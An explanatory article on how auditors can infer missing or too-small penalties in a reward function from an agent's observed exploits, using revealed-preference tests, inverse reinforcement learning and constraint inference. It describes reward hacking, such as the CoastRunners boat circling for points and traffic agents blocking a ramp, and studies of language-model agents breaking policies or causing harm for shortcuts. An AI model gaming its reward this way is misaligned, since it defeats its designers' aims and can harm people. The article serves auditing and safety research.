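# Inferring which harms a reward function fails to penalize from an agent's observed exploits

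## The objectives behind an agent's behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by scoring what it does. The reward function is the rule that turns each action or finished task into a number, and training adjusts the agent so that these numbers tend to rise. Sometimes an agent earns a high score by doing something its designers did not want. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming, and a single instance of it is an exploit.

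An agent's exploits are evidence about the reward function that trained it. If a household robot knocks over a vase to save two seconds, its reward function probably penalized breaking vases little or not at all. Auditors and regulators often have access to an agent but not to its reward function, so it matters to them how much they can infer from the agent's behaviour, and whether they can identify the harms that the reward function fails to penalize.

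### Policies, features and weights

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) uses the standard formal definition, in which a policy assigns a probability to each available action in each state of the world. The agent's return is the sum of the rewards it collects, usually with later rewards counting for less. The value of a policy π, written J(π), is its average return. Training searches for policies with a higher J but may well stop before finding the best one.

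Many reward functions are weighted sums:

R = w1·f1 + w2·f2 + ...

Each f is a feature, a measurable aspect of the outcome such as minutes taken or objects broken. Each w is a weight, the amount that one unit of the feature adds to or subtracts from the reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) uses this form for rewards that a designer writes by hand, and measures the features over a whole course of action.

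A robot that carries parcels through a house might receive a reward of 10 for each delivery, minus 0.1 for each minute and 2 for each broken object. A careful delivery that takes 20 minutes earns 10 − 2 = 8. A rushed one that takes 5 minutes and breaks a vase earns less, 10 − 0.5 − 2 = 7.5. If the designer lowers the penalty for breakage from 2 to 1, the rushed delivery earns 8.5, and a robot that maximizes reward will break the vase even though the reward still penalizes breakage.

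### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a well-known exploit by an agent that played the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Players score by hitting targets along the route and earn nothing directly for progress round the course, although most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, ahead of the other boats. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored 20 percent above the human average even though it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track.

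Google DeepMind (2020) described the targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward, meaning small rewards along the way that make a task easier to learn. Such rewards can change which policy is best, and in this game they made circling earn more reward than racing.

The reward function gave a positive weight to hitting targets and no direct weight to finishing the race. It is less certain how it treated fires and collisions, but any points the agent lost for them were fewer than the points it earned in the lagoon.

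### Intended objective, training reward, as-if reward

"The boat's objective" could mean at least three things. The intended objective is what the designers wanted, which was to win races. The training reward is the function that computed rewards during training, which was the game's score. An as-if reward is any function that would explain the behaviour if the agent were pursuing it, whether or not anyone ever used it. The score is one as-if reward for the boat. A reward for staying in the lagoon would also explain much of the recorded behaviour, as would some less plausible rewards.

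An observer can infer from behaviour only an as-if reward, meaning one the agent acts as if it were maximizing. Economists call this kind of reasoning revealed preference when they infer what people value from what they chose and what they could have chosen instead. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) draws the parallel with inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a family of methods that estimate a reward function from behaviour. It also notes that whether the estimated reward matches the demonstrator's real intentions matters little to someone who only wants to imitate the demonstrator. The match does matter to an auditor, because the audit is about something that exists apart from the behaviour, namely a reward function on a company's servers or a decision by the people who wrote it.

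The reward an agent acts as if it is maximizing can differ from the reward it was trained on. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) describe agents whose abilities carry over to a new situation but whose learned goal does not carry over as intended, even though the training reward was correct. An auditor who attributed the faulty goal to the training reward would report a defect that the reward does not have.

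The other gap is between the training reward and what the designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward as evidence of what its designer wants, given the training situations the designer had in mind. This gap was wide in CoastRunners, where OpenAI used the game's own score and assumed it would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. An auditor who reconstructed that score perfectly from the boat's circling would still be wrong to conclude that OpenAI did not care whether boats finish races.

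An auditor who wants to repair the reward only has to infer the training reward from the agent's behaviour, but one who wants to say what a company cared about or neglected must also infer that from the reward.

### Three kinds of missing penalty

A penalty can be missing because the reward has no term for the harm. The parcel robot's engineers may never have thought of vases, or the robot may have no sensor that registers breakage. The term may also exist but have a weight of zero, so the software counts broken objects but the count doesn't affect the reward. Or the weight may be nonzero but too small to deter the harm, like the penalty of 1 in the example above.

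An absent term and a term of weight zero give the same total reward for every action, so they have the same effect on training, but they need different repairs. If the term is absent, somebody must first find a way to measure the harm, which may be the hardest part of the job for something like "community well-being". If the weight is zero, the measurement already exists, and the repair is to change the weight and find out why it was zero (perhaps a default setting or a deliberate choice). A weight that is too small needs calibration, because the exploit will survive too small an increase, while too large an increase may make the robot avoid moving near furniture.

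Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine faulty rewards in four simulated settings: road traffic, COVID policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on the faulty rewards and scored them on the true ones. They group the faults into three categories. A misweighted reward includes the right considerations in the wrong proportions. A reward with an ontological error uses a different measure for the same concept, such as average speed in place of commuting time. A reward with a scope error measures the right thing over only part of the relevant domain, as when a city monitors speeds only on highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets.

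Four of the nine rewards were misweighted. The true reward fell when the penalty on lane changes was too small. In the main comparison, it did not fall when the terms for acceleration, health cost or smooth movement were underweighted, although longer training in Riverraid on a reward that underpenalized jerky movement eventually lowered the true reward. Two other rewards left out a cost entirely, the political cost of COVID restrictions in one and the economic cost of treatment in the other, and the true reward fell in both. Six cases are too few to tell whether underweighting a cost or leaving it out is worse, but they show that a penalty can be too small without any exploit appearing. An audit that starts from exploits will therefore miss some inadequate penalties.

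An audit based on observed exploits will miss more unpenalized harms when the agent is weak. In one traffic simulation, the reward was the average speed of all cars, and the true aim was a short average commute. Smaller neural networks learned to merge a car onto the highway with only a slight slowdown for the others. Larger ones kept the car stopped on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because the cars on the main road greatly outnumber those waiting to join it, but made the average commute much longer. The reward function was the same in both cases, yet an auditor who saw only the smaller networks would have had no exploit to reason from.

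### Why omitted harms get exploited

An agent can cause a harm without any preference for it, simply because avoiding the harm would use up something the agent could use to gain reward. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) makes this precise with a model in which a person cares about L attributes of the world and wants more of each, but the reward mentions only J of them (J < L). A shared constraint limits how much of the attributes is feasible, as if all of them came out of one budget.

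Their first theorem says that if an agent optimizes the incomplete reward and settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value in that state. Suppose an omitted attribute were still above its minimum. Lowering it slightly would free some of the budget, which the agent could use to increase an attribute that the reward includes. The reward would then rise, so the agent could not have been at its optimum.

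The paper's example is a content recommender whose designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Setting each attribute to 5 reaches this limit and gives a utility of 20. If the reward counts only revenue and engagement, the system maximizes it by letting diversity and well-being drop to zero and raising the other two to about 7.1 each. The reward rises from 10 to about 14.1, while the designer's utility falls from 20 to about 14.1.

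That loss has a limit, but a second theorem in the paper gives conditions under which it can be arbitrarily large. Loosely, pushing the world too far in any direction must make it either infeasible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns or rising costs in each attribute help create these conditions.

These results depend heavily on the shared budget. If the parcel robot's shortest route never passes a vase, protecting the vases uses none of that budget, so the robot has no reason to break any, whatever the reward omits. The theorem also shows that omission leads to harm, whereas an auditor wants to infer omission from harm. An attribute that has collapsed to its floor may be missing from the reward, but it can also collapse because its weight is too small.

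### A formal definition of reward hacking

Skalse and colleagues ask when it is possible at all for a gain in the reward to be a loss for the designer. They compare a true reward with a proxy, the imperfect reward that training uses. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_true(π) < J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′).

The proxy ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. An observed exploit reveals such a pair. In the boat race, for example, the proxy ranks circling the lagoon above finishing the race. Someone has to know the intended objective to recognize the exploit, because the score alone doesn't show that anything went wrong.

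In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Whether wrong weights are safe also depends on the rooms' true values. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward of 1 for each is safe, but if the kitchen is worth 3, equal rewards can lead the robot to clean the other two rooms instead.

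The safe cases exist because the robot has only eight sets of rooms to choose from. If an agent can mix its actions with any probabilities, a pair of rewards is unhackable only when both rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. By this standard, practically every omission makes a reward hackable. The paper that proposes the definition concedes that it is arguably too strict and that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that hackability does not determine whether the trained policy does good or harm.

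*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition of reward hacking that is easier to use on a real system because it gives an auditor a definite point of comparison. This is a base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulation, under which the proxy correlates with the true reward. Optimizing the proxy counts as reward hacking if the result has a lower true reward than the base policy.

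### Rewards learned from human judgements

Nobody can write down the features of a good answer to an arbitrary question, so language models often get their reward from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People pick the better answer from each of many pairs. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and its output serves as the reward for training the language model. Leike, Krueger and colleagues, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, argue that the system should learn the reward from interaction with users because users often have only an implicit understanding of what they want. The learned reward may be only part of the total reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give the example of a coding agent whose reward could combine the number of unit tests passed, human judgements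 and a written constitution.

A reward model has no list of weights to check for gaps, but the three kinds of missing penalty still have rough counterparts. The people comparing answers may never have seen the harm, may have seen it and ignored it, or may have disliked it less than they liked a confident tone. Telling these apart requires the comparison data, or at least the reward model.

### What the auditor holds

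How much anyone can infer depends on what they have to work with. Four situations matter:

- Outputs only. The auditor can send inputs and read what comes back. This is enough to find exploits, but not to show that reward-based training caused them.
- The models before and after reward-based training. The difference between the two separates what that stage of training changed from what the baseline model did already.
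- Training checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved along the way. With these the auditor can see when a behaviour appeared and whether it grew as training went on.
- The reward itself, as code or as a reward model. The auditor can score a harmful action directly and look for the missing penalty.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes black-box access to a model (its inputs and outputs), grey-box access (some of its internals) and white-box access (all of its internals, including its parameters). It classes access to training methods, code and data separately, as outside-the-box access. A training reward would also fall into this last category, so an auditor could have every parameter of a model without having the reward function used to train it.

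In practice outsiders often get less than that. Companies often restrict them to black-box access, sometimes with the model's written reasoning, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). In June 2026 the evaluation group METR (2026) listed what OpenAI had provided for its review of GPT-5.6 Sol: the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought, a setup guide and answers to a questionnaire. The list includes neither earlier checkpoints nor a reward function. For GPT-5, OpenAI did give outside testers early checkpoints.

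Pressure for more access has grown since. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence, including that training did not reward the model for subverting its developers. Outputs alone cannot settle that claim, because it is about the training reward. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Such access could let an outsider examine the training reward directly, with much less need to infer it.

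## What a single exploit reveals about a penalty

When an agent causes a harm to gain something, the size of the gain limits how heavily its as-if reward can penalize the harm. An auditor finds this limit by comparing what the agent did with what it could have done instead.

### The choice inequality

Suppose an agent could have brought about outcome A or outcome B, and brought about A. If it was maximizing a weighted sum of features, A must have earned at least as much reward as B:

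w·f(A) ≥ w·f(B)

Here w·f(A) is shorthand for the weighted sum of the features of outcome A. Any feature with the same value in both outcomes cancels. So if A differs from B by one extra unit of a harm with penalty c, plus some gain, the inequality reduces to

c ≤ the reward gained by causing the harm.

For example, a delivery robot might lose 1 point a minute and c points for each flowerbed it crosses, where the auditor doesn't know c. The robot drives across a bed and arrives in 10 minutes, when the path around it would have taken 14. It lost 10 + c points by crossing and would have lost 14 on the path, so c ≤ 4. On another day the robot makes a 1-minute detour to avoid a similar bed, which implies that c ≥ 1, so the penalty is between 1 and 4 points.

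Whether the robot's penalty is too low depends on an outside standard. Suppose the town has a public rule that robots should accept a delay of up to 30 minutes to spare a bed. That rule amounts to a penalty of 30. The robot's penalty is at most 4, so it is too low by a factor of at least 7.5. The auditor can report this without learning the exact value of c.

An exploit for a smaller gain puts a tighter upper limit on the penalty. If the robot crosses a bed to save 5 seconds, then c ≤ 5/60, or about 0.083, so the penalty is at most 1/360 of the town's standard. Penalties of zero and 0.05 both fit this limit, so the auditor still can't tell whether the engineers left flowerbeds out or gave them a very small weight.

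A crossing that saves no time would give c ≤ 0, meaning that crossing the bed either has no effect on the reward or increases it. But this is also the kind of crossing that a slightly clumsy robot is most likely to make by accident.

### Allowing for mistakes

No trained agent maximizes its reward perfectly. A common model of this makes the probability that an agent chooses an option proportional to exp(β × reward), where a higher β means the agent chooses high-reward options more reliably. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) applies this model to a robot learning from a person's choices, but an auditor can use it just as well to learn from a robot's choices.

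With β = 1, a robot whose true penalty c is 1 would still cross a bed to save 5 seconds about 29 percent of the time, so one such crossing is poor evidence that c is below 0.083. But it is excellent evidence that c is below 30, because a robot with a penalty of 30 would make that crossing about once in ten trillion opportunities. Real robots have faulty sensors and software bugs, so the one-in-ten-trillion figure is not realistic. Still, an auditor needs much less data to show that a penalty falls far short of a standard than to measure the penalty.

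### Weights have no natural unit

A robot that loses 10 points per minute of delay and 40 per flowerbed will behave the same as one that loses 1 point per minute and 4 per flowerbed. Choices reveal only the ratio between the two weights, so "c ≤ 4" means that a flowerbed counts for no more than 4 minutes of delay. Economists face the same limit when they use choices to estimate the weights that governments give to competing aims.

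The comparison with the town's rule still holds, since the rule is also in minutes. But the ratio doesn't show which penalty to fix, because the engineers may have set the one for flowerbeds too low or the one for lateness too high. Other harms can help distinguish these two errors. If the robot also bumps over kerbs and crowds pedestrians to save a few seconds, an excessive penalty for lateness would explain all three behaviours.

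With several unknown weights, each observed choice rules out some combinations of them. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) describe each comparison as a flat boundary that divides the space of possible weights in two, with the weights that fit the behaviour on one side. The overlap of all these half-spaces is the set of rewards that would make the observed policy optimal.

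That set always includes the reward in which every weight is zero, which is consistent with any behaviour because it gives the agent no reason to prefer anything. The flowerbed calculation avoids this problem only because it assumes that the robot's reward penalizes time. That assumption is safe for a robot in a hurry, but an auditor has to make a similar one in every case.

### What the agent could have done instead

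The inequality compares the chosen outcome with an alternative, so it fails if the alternative was not available. If roadworks had blocked the path, the crossing would set no limit on c. The limit also depends on what the agent believed. If the robot's map had wrongly shown the path as taking 40 minutes longer, the crossing would show only that c ≤ 40.

The auditor must also count everything the robot gained. Suppose the path is steep, and the reward deducts 2 points for the extra battery power needed to climb it. The robot then gained 6 points by crossing, 4 from time and 2 from power, so the correct limit is c ≤ 6. If the auditor overlooks a gain, the limit will be too low. The limit still holds if the auditor overlooks another penalty for crossing, such as one for muddy wheels. If the robot gained only the 4 points from time, for example, the penalties for the bed and the mud total at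 most 4, so the penalty for the bed alone is also at most 4.

Freedman and colleagues study what happens when an observer is wrong about the available options. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she never noticed the cheaper, larger packet beside it. An observer who assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

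Another test used simulated grids with patches of lava. In one grid, a simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal and demonstrated a long one that touched the lava. A route that avoided the lava without reaching the goal would have scored better, and the learning robot wrongly assumed that the person had considered and rejected it. The robot's policy scored 0.666 lower than it would have if the robot had known which routes the person considered, in a setting where reaching the goal was worth 2.

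In the randomized trials, the median loss from such errors was zero, since the mistaken belief often led to the same best policy anyway. But the worst errors were severe, and in extreme cases the robot's beliefs moved strongly towards the opposite of the true reward.

### Why good behaviour is weaker evidence

An exploit puts an upper limit on a penalty, while good behaviour puts a lower limit on it only if the agent knew it had the harmful option.

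A robot that always keeps to the path may have a large penalty for crossing flowerbeds, or it may be working behind a fence, using a map that marks flowerbeds as walls, or running a route planner that searches only paths. In the last three cases, c could be zero. Likewise, the considerate merging by the smaller networks in Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation was not evidence of a penalty for blocking the ramp.

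An exploit is easier to interpret because it proves that the agent could cause the harm. The auditor still has to show that a harmless alternative existed and that the agent knew of it. This is usually the easier task, since the harmless alternative is often the ordinary way of doing the job, and the auditor may find the agent doing it that way at other times.

A second reason good behaviour tends to prove little is that a detour shows only that the penalty is at least as large as the time the detour adds. A thousand detours of 1 minute each show that c ≥ 1, and another thousand would not raise that bound. To show that the robot meets the town's standard, someone has to give it a chance to save 30 minutes by crossing a bed and then see it go round. Ordinary deliveries will rarely provide that chance. A single deliberate exploit may be enough to show that a penalty is too low, even when a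 long record of harmless operation has left it almost unmeasured.

### When choices contradict each other

Suppose the robot crosses one bed to save 1 minute and later spends 3 extra minutes going round another. The first choice implies c ≤ 1 and the second implies c ≥ 3, so no single penalty fits both. The reward may penalize crossing some beds more than others, for instance if the second bed held prize roses, or the robot may have been choosing at random. Either way, the auditor shouldn't report a value for c.

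Economists have a general test for contradictions of this kind, the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). A shopper reveals a preference for the basket she bought over every basket that would have cost no more on the same day. GARP rules out any cycle of these preferences in which at least one rejected basket was strictly cheaper than the one bought. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a record of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous utility function, in which more is better, would explain every purchase in it, as the theorem is stated in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024).

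Polisson and Quah (2012), in *Revealed Preference in a Discrete Consumption Space*, give a small case that fails, with two goods here called apples and pears.

- On the first day both cost 3, and the shopper buys 1 apple and 2 pears for 9. Two apples would have cost 6, so she reveals that she prefers the mixed basket to two apples.
- On the second day apples cost 6 and pears cost 2, and she buys 2 apples for 12. The mixed basket would have cost 10, so now she reveals the opposite preference.

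If she had instead spent her 12 on 6 pears on the second day, the record would pass. Six pears would have cost 18 on the first day, twice what she spent, so choosing the mixed basket that day didn't show that she preferred it to 6 pears. A shopper who wants as many pieces of fruit as possible would make both purchases, because 9 could buy at most 3 pieces on the first day and 12 could buy at most 6 on the second.

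The theorem depends on the assumption that "more is better". Dziewulski and colleagues point out that without some such assumption, a shopper who is indifferent between all baskets could have bought anything, so every record would pass. This indifference is equivalent to the all-zero reward.

Another technical problem is that the robot can only cross a whole number of flowerbeds. Polisson and Quah show that when goods come only in whole units, a shopper can maximize her utility and still violate GARP, because her leftover change is too small to buy anything. The problem disappears if she can spend the change on a divisible good that she always wants more of, and for the delivery robot, time is such a good.

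A few careless choices can also make a long record fail the test. Afriat therefore measured how badly a record fails. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes his index, which shrinks every budget by the same factor until the contradictions disappear. In the failing example, the contradiction disappears once the budgets fall just below 10/12 of their original size, so the index is about 0.83. Roughly, the shopper behaves like someone who pursues a consistent aim but may waste up to 17 percent of her money. The index is more useful to an auditor than a pass-or-fail result, since an agent that scores 0.99 probably has a stable trade-off worth estimating.

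Passing Afriat's test establishes only that the agent's choices are consistent with maximizing some reward. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, stresses that the data determine only a set of possible utility functions, and that any rescaling which preserves the order of the options fits equally well. The flowerbed calculation gave actual numbers because it assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of minutes and beds, an assumption Afriat's test does not make.

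### Varying the gain from a harm

An auditor who can set up the robot's choices doesn't have to wait for informative ones. The first two observations established that c lies between 1 and 4, so the auditor arranges a delivery on which crossing the bed saves 2.5 minutes. If the robot goes round, c is at least 2.5, and the auditor sets the saving at 3.25 minutes for the next delivery. This time the robot crosses, so c is at most 3.25. It crosses again on a third delivery, when the saving is 2.875 minutes, so c is at most 2.875. Three tests have narrowed the interval from 3 minutes to less than half a minute, and each further test at the midpoint halves it again.

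The auditor should change only the saving between tests, keeping the bed, parcel and weather the same, and should confirm that both routes appear on the robot's map. If the robot's choices are noisy, the auditor should repeat each test, and the best estimate of c is the saving at which the robot crosses about half the time. Someone with the written reward could check the method by calculating this point and comparing it with the estimate.

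A regulator may not need to know c. It can check the town's rule by offering the robot a saving of 30 minutes and seeing whether it goes round. Brown and colleagues compare this kind of check to a driver's test, in which the tester can give any agent the same set of questions. The number of queries needed to estimate a reward grows with the precision wanted, though only logarithmically. They prove that under certain conditions, checking a reward against a known standard takes a fixed number of queries, and that two test environments can be enough to cover an infinite family of situations if the tester can design them freely.

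The proofs rely on the strong assumptions that the robot is rational and that its reward is a weighted sum of features the tester knows. According to the paper, a tester who can only watch what the robot does can never verify exact agreement. A robot that cares about nothing might go round the flowerbed by luck, so it makes sense to run even a one-question test more than once.

### Testing radars

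The fullest attempt to apply these ideas to machines concerns radars. In *Identifying Cognitive Radars*, Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues (2020) imagine an enemy radar observing a drone. The drone's operators want to know whether the radar is adapting its signals to maximize some objective, and if so, which one.

To use Afriat's theorem, the operators need something that behaves like prices and a budget. The drone's manoeuvres serve as the prices, and the accuracy with which the radar measures each aspect of the drone's motion serves as the quantity bought. The radar has limited resources, so more accuracy on one aspect means less on another, and each new manoeuvre changes that trade-off. The auditor used the same method with the flowerbed, but the operators vary several prices at once.

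The experiments were simulations. In one, the researchers programmed a radar to maximize the product of two accuracies and gave it 50 random manoeuvres. Its responses passed Afriat's test, as did those of a radar that maximized the sum. The objective reconstructed for the second radar had straight contour lines, as a sum should. When the radar responded at random, its responses failed the test with high probability.

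Measurement errors made the problem much harder. In a second set of simulations, the radar divided its time between three targets over 20 rounds, and the observers could measure the division only approximately. With randomly chosen manoeuvres and a moderate amount of noise, the test could not distinguish a radar maximizing a fixed objective from one whose priorities changed at random every round. When the researchers used an algorithm to search for more revealing manoeuvres, the rate at which the test misclassified the random radar as a maximizer fell from 1 to about 0.2. The test was set to reject a genuine maximizer at most 5 percent of the time.

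This last result is probably the most useful for auditors. A badly chosen set of tests can be nearly worthless, even when run carefully. In the flowerbed example, if every crossing on the test course saves an hour, a robot with a penalty of 50 crosses just as readily as a robot with no penalty.

The radar work is a proof of concept for detecting objectives and did not test for missing penalties. To find a missing penalty this way, an auditor would have to include the harm among the things the system trades off, for instance by treating "flowerbeds spared" as one of the goods. Krishnamurthy's monograph also shows that a system can deliberately act so that such tests are uninformative.

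### Language models

*Instrumental Choices* (2026) varied what language-model agents could gain by breaking a stated policy, using realistic tasks where a violation offered a shortcut. Violations were rare overall. Making the shortcut more useful, or indispensable, affected the violation rate more than raising the stakes of the task or adding language about threats to the model's existence. The choice inequality predicts roughly this pattern if the agents respond to how much a violation adds to their chance of success. The result also suggests that an auditor should vary what the harmful action achieves rather than rely on more dramatic wording in the prompt.

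The choice of unit is harder for a language model than for a robot, because there may be no obvious equivalent of minutes. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) builds a scale by having models compare harms with one another. It sets a model's assigned goal against eighteen harms in three tiers of severity. One of the most serious is disabling a hospital's patient-monitoring system for an hour. Four other outcomes with stated quantities help anchor the scale. Some versions of the test describe the harm, while another gives only the facts and leaves the model to infer the harm. An auditor needs both kinds, because a model that causes a harm only when it isn't mentioned may not have noticed it, and its choice would then be weak evidence about the penalty.

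It is less clear whether language models have trade-offs stable enough to measure. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that every model it tested preferred more to less and rarely had circular preferences, but economically irrelevant features also affected their choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that such results vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject matter. It adds that the theory assumes a single agent choosing within explicit budgets, whereas these experiments have to treat the prompt as something like a budget.

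A penalty estimated from one prompt may not hold for the next, even with the same model. As a partial remedy, *Revealed Rationality* proposes fixing the model's role or persona within each batch of questions and testing for consistency within that role.

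## Estimating weights and prohibitions from many observed choices

A log of several hundred deliveries gives an auditor several hundred inequalities like those above, and some will contradict each other because the robot makes mistakes. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods combine the whole log into an estimate of the reward function. They require a record of what the agent did in each situation and a model of its surroundings, including what would have happened if it had acted differently. They differ mainly in how they treat mistakes and choose between rewards that fit the log equally well.

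### The widest margin

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's method, from 2000, assumes that the agent makes no mistakes. It looks for a reward under which the agent's action in every state is at least as good as any alternative. Yang, Qiao and colleagues (2015), in *Gaussian process-based algorithmic trading strategy identification*, write this condition as

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every action a

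Here r lists the reward of each state, γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and I is the identity matrix. P_π and P_a contain the probabilities of moving from one state to another under the agent's policy and under action a. The expression (I − γP_π)⁻¹ r gives the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state onwards. So the condition is the choice inequality with expected later rewards included.

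Many rewards satisfy this condition, including the all-zero one. Ng and Russell pick one by maximizing

Σ [Q(s, a*) − max Q(s, a)] − λ Σ |r(s)|

where Q(s, a) is the total reward expected from taking action a in state s and following the usual policy afterwards. The square brackets hold the margin, which is how far the agent's own action a* beats the best of the others. The last term is a charge for large rewards, and λ sets its size.

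For the delivery robot, this rule can give an arbitrary answer. Suppose each minute loses the robot 1 point, and it crosses one flowerbed to save 4 minutes but makes a 1-minute detour around another. The penalty c for crossing a bed is then between 1 and 4. The two margins, 4 − c and c − 1, always add up to 3, so the method returns the smallest value, c = 1, because it penalizes large rewards. If the robot also makes a 1-minute detour around a third bed, the total margin becomes c + 2 and the estimate jumps to 4 (unless λ is 1 or more). But the extra detour isn't evidence for a higher penalty, since c could still be anything from 1 to 4.

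The term that shrinks rewards toward zero causes a worse problem when the log contains no evidence about a harm. If the robot never had the option of driving through a pond, the penalty for ponds doesn't affect any margin, so the method sets it to zero. An auditor could easily mistake that zero for evidence that the reward function doesn't penalize driving through ponds.

### Making better choices more probable

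Maximum-entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, allows for mistakes. It applies the exponential rule from the previous section to whole courses of action. As Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it, the probability of a course of action ξ is

P(ξ) = exp(β R(ξ)) / Z

where R(ξ) is its total reward. Z is the sum of exp(β R) over every possible course of action, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. That sum is easy for a robot with four routes and hopeless for a language model, so contrastive methods for language models compare samples of text instead.

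To fit the weights, the auditor's software starts with guessed values and calculates how often an agent with those weights would take each route. It then compares the predicted averages, such as minutes taken and beds crossed, with the averages in the log. The fit is best when these match, so the software raises the penalty if the simulated agent crosses too many beds and lowers it if the agent crosses too few.

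Suppose that a robot has 100 opportunities to save 2 minutes by crossing a bed and takes 27 of them. With β = 1, the best estimate of c is 3. With β = 0.5, it is 4, because a less reliable robot would cross that often despite a higher penalty. The auditor can't distinguish these two explanations if every crossing saves the same amount, so the log must include deliveries with a different saving. If the robot also crosses 73 times out of 100 when the saving is 4 minutes, only a β of about 1 and a c of about 3 fit both results.

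The exponential rule assumes that mistakes are rarer when they lose more reward, and that they have no other pattern. A systematic fault breaks this assumption. If the robot's map always shows the path as 2 minutes longer than it is, the robot will cross more often than it should, and the estimate of c will be 2 points too low, however long the log is.

### A distribution over rewards

Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir's Bayesian IRL, from 2007, returns a probability for every candidate reward instead of a single best one. Yang and colleagues give the formula as

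p(r | O) ∝ p(r) × Π p(a | s, r)

The prior p(r) is how probable the auditor thought reward r before seeing the log O. The product multiplies together the probabilities that an agent with reward r would have made each recorded choice. Any assumption about the agent's mistakes goes into p(a | s, r), for which the exponential rule is often used.

A robot makes a 1-minute detour around a flowerbed on three deliveries and crosses the bed on a fourth. An auditor starts out thinking that the penalty for crossing is equally likely to be 0, 3 or 30, the town's standard. With β = 1, the probability after these four choices is about 15 percent for a penalty of 0, 85 percent for 3 and practically zero for 30. A second auditor, who started out 90 percent sure that the penalty was 0 and split the rest equally between 3 and 30, would still give 0 a probability of 76 percent. The two auditors disagree about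 whether the engineers forgot flowerbeds, but both conclude that the penalty is far below the standard.

If the robot never had the option of driving through a pond, the auditor's final probabilities for the pond penalty are the same as the initial ones. The auditor can then tell that the log contained no evidence about ponds, which makes the Bayesian method safer than the margin method for finding missing penalties. However, the Bayesian method takes a lot of computation, and for realistic problems the software usually has to approximate the distribution by drawing a large random sample of reward functions.

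### Inferring prohibitions

Engineers sometimes forbid an action outright instead of attaching a penalty to it. Inverse constraint inference takes the reward as known and searches for the smallest set of such prohibitions that explains why the agent passed up reward it could have had.

Suppose a robot has four routes to a house: across a flowerbed (10 minutes), across a lawn (11), along a path (14) and through a pond (40). In 20 deliveries it crosses the bed 17 times and takes the path 3 times. The auditor assumes that the robot loses 1 point per minute and that β = 1. Scobee and Sastry's procedure then runs as follows:

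1. Calculate what a robot with this reward and no prohibitions would do. It would cross the bed 72 percent of the time and the lawn 27 percent, take the path about 1 percent of the time and almost never enter the pond.
2. Discard every candidate prohibition that the real robot has broken. This removes "no flowerbeds" and "no paths".
3. From the remaining candidates, adopt the one that rules out the largest share of the expected behaviour. This is "no lawns", which rules out 27 percent.
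4. Recalculate with the new prohibition in place, and repeat until the next one would barely improve the fit. "No ponds" would rule out almost nothing, so the procedure stops here.

The procedure works because prohibiting some routes makes every remaining route more probable. Given a set of prohibitions C, the probability of the whole log is the product of exp(R(ξ)) over the N recorded routes, divided by Z(C)^N, where Z(C) is the sum of exp(R(ξ)) over all the routes C allows. The rewards of the recorded routes are fixed, so C affects this probability only through Z(C), which shrinks as prohibitions remove routes. Adding prohibitions for as long as the probability rises would forbid everything the robot has not been seen to do, so the method needs a stopping rule.

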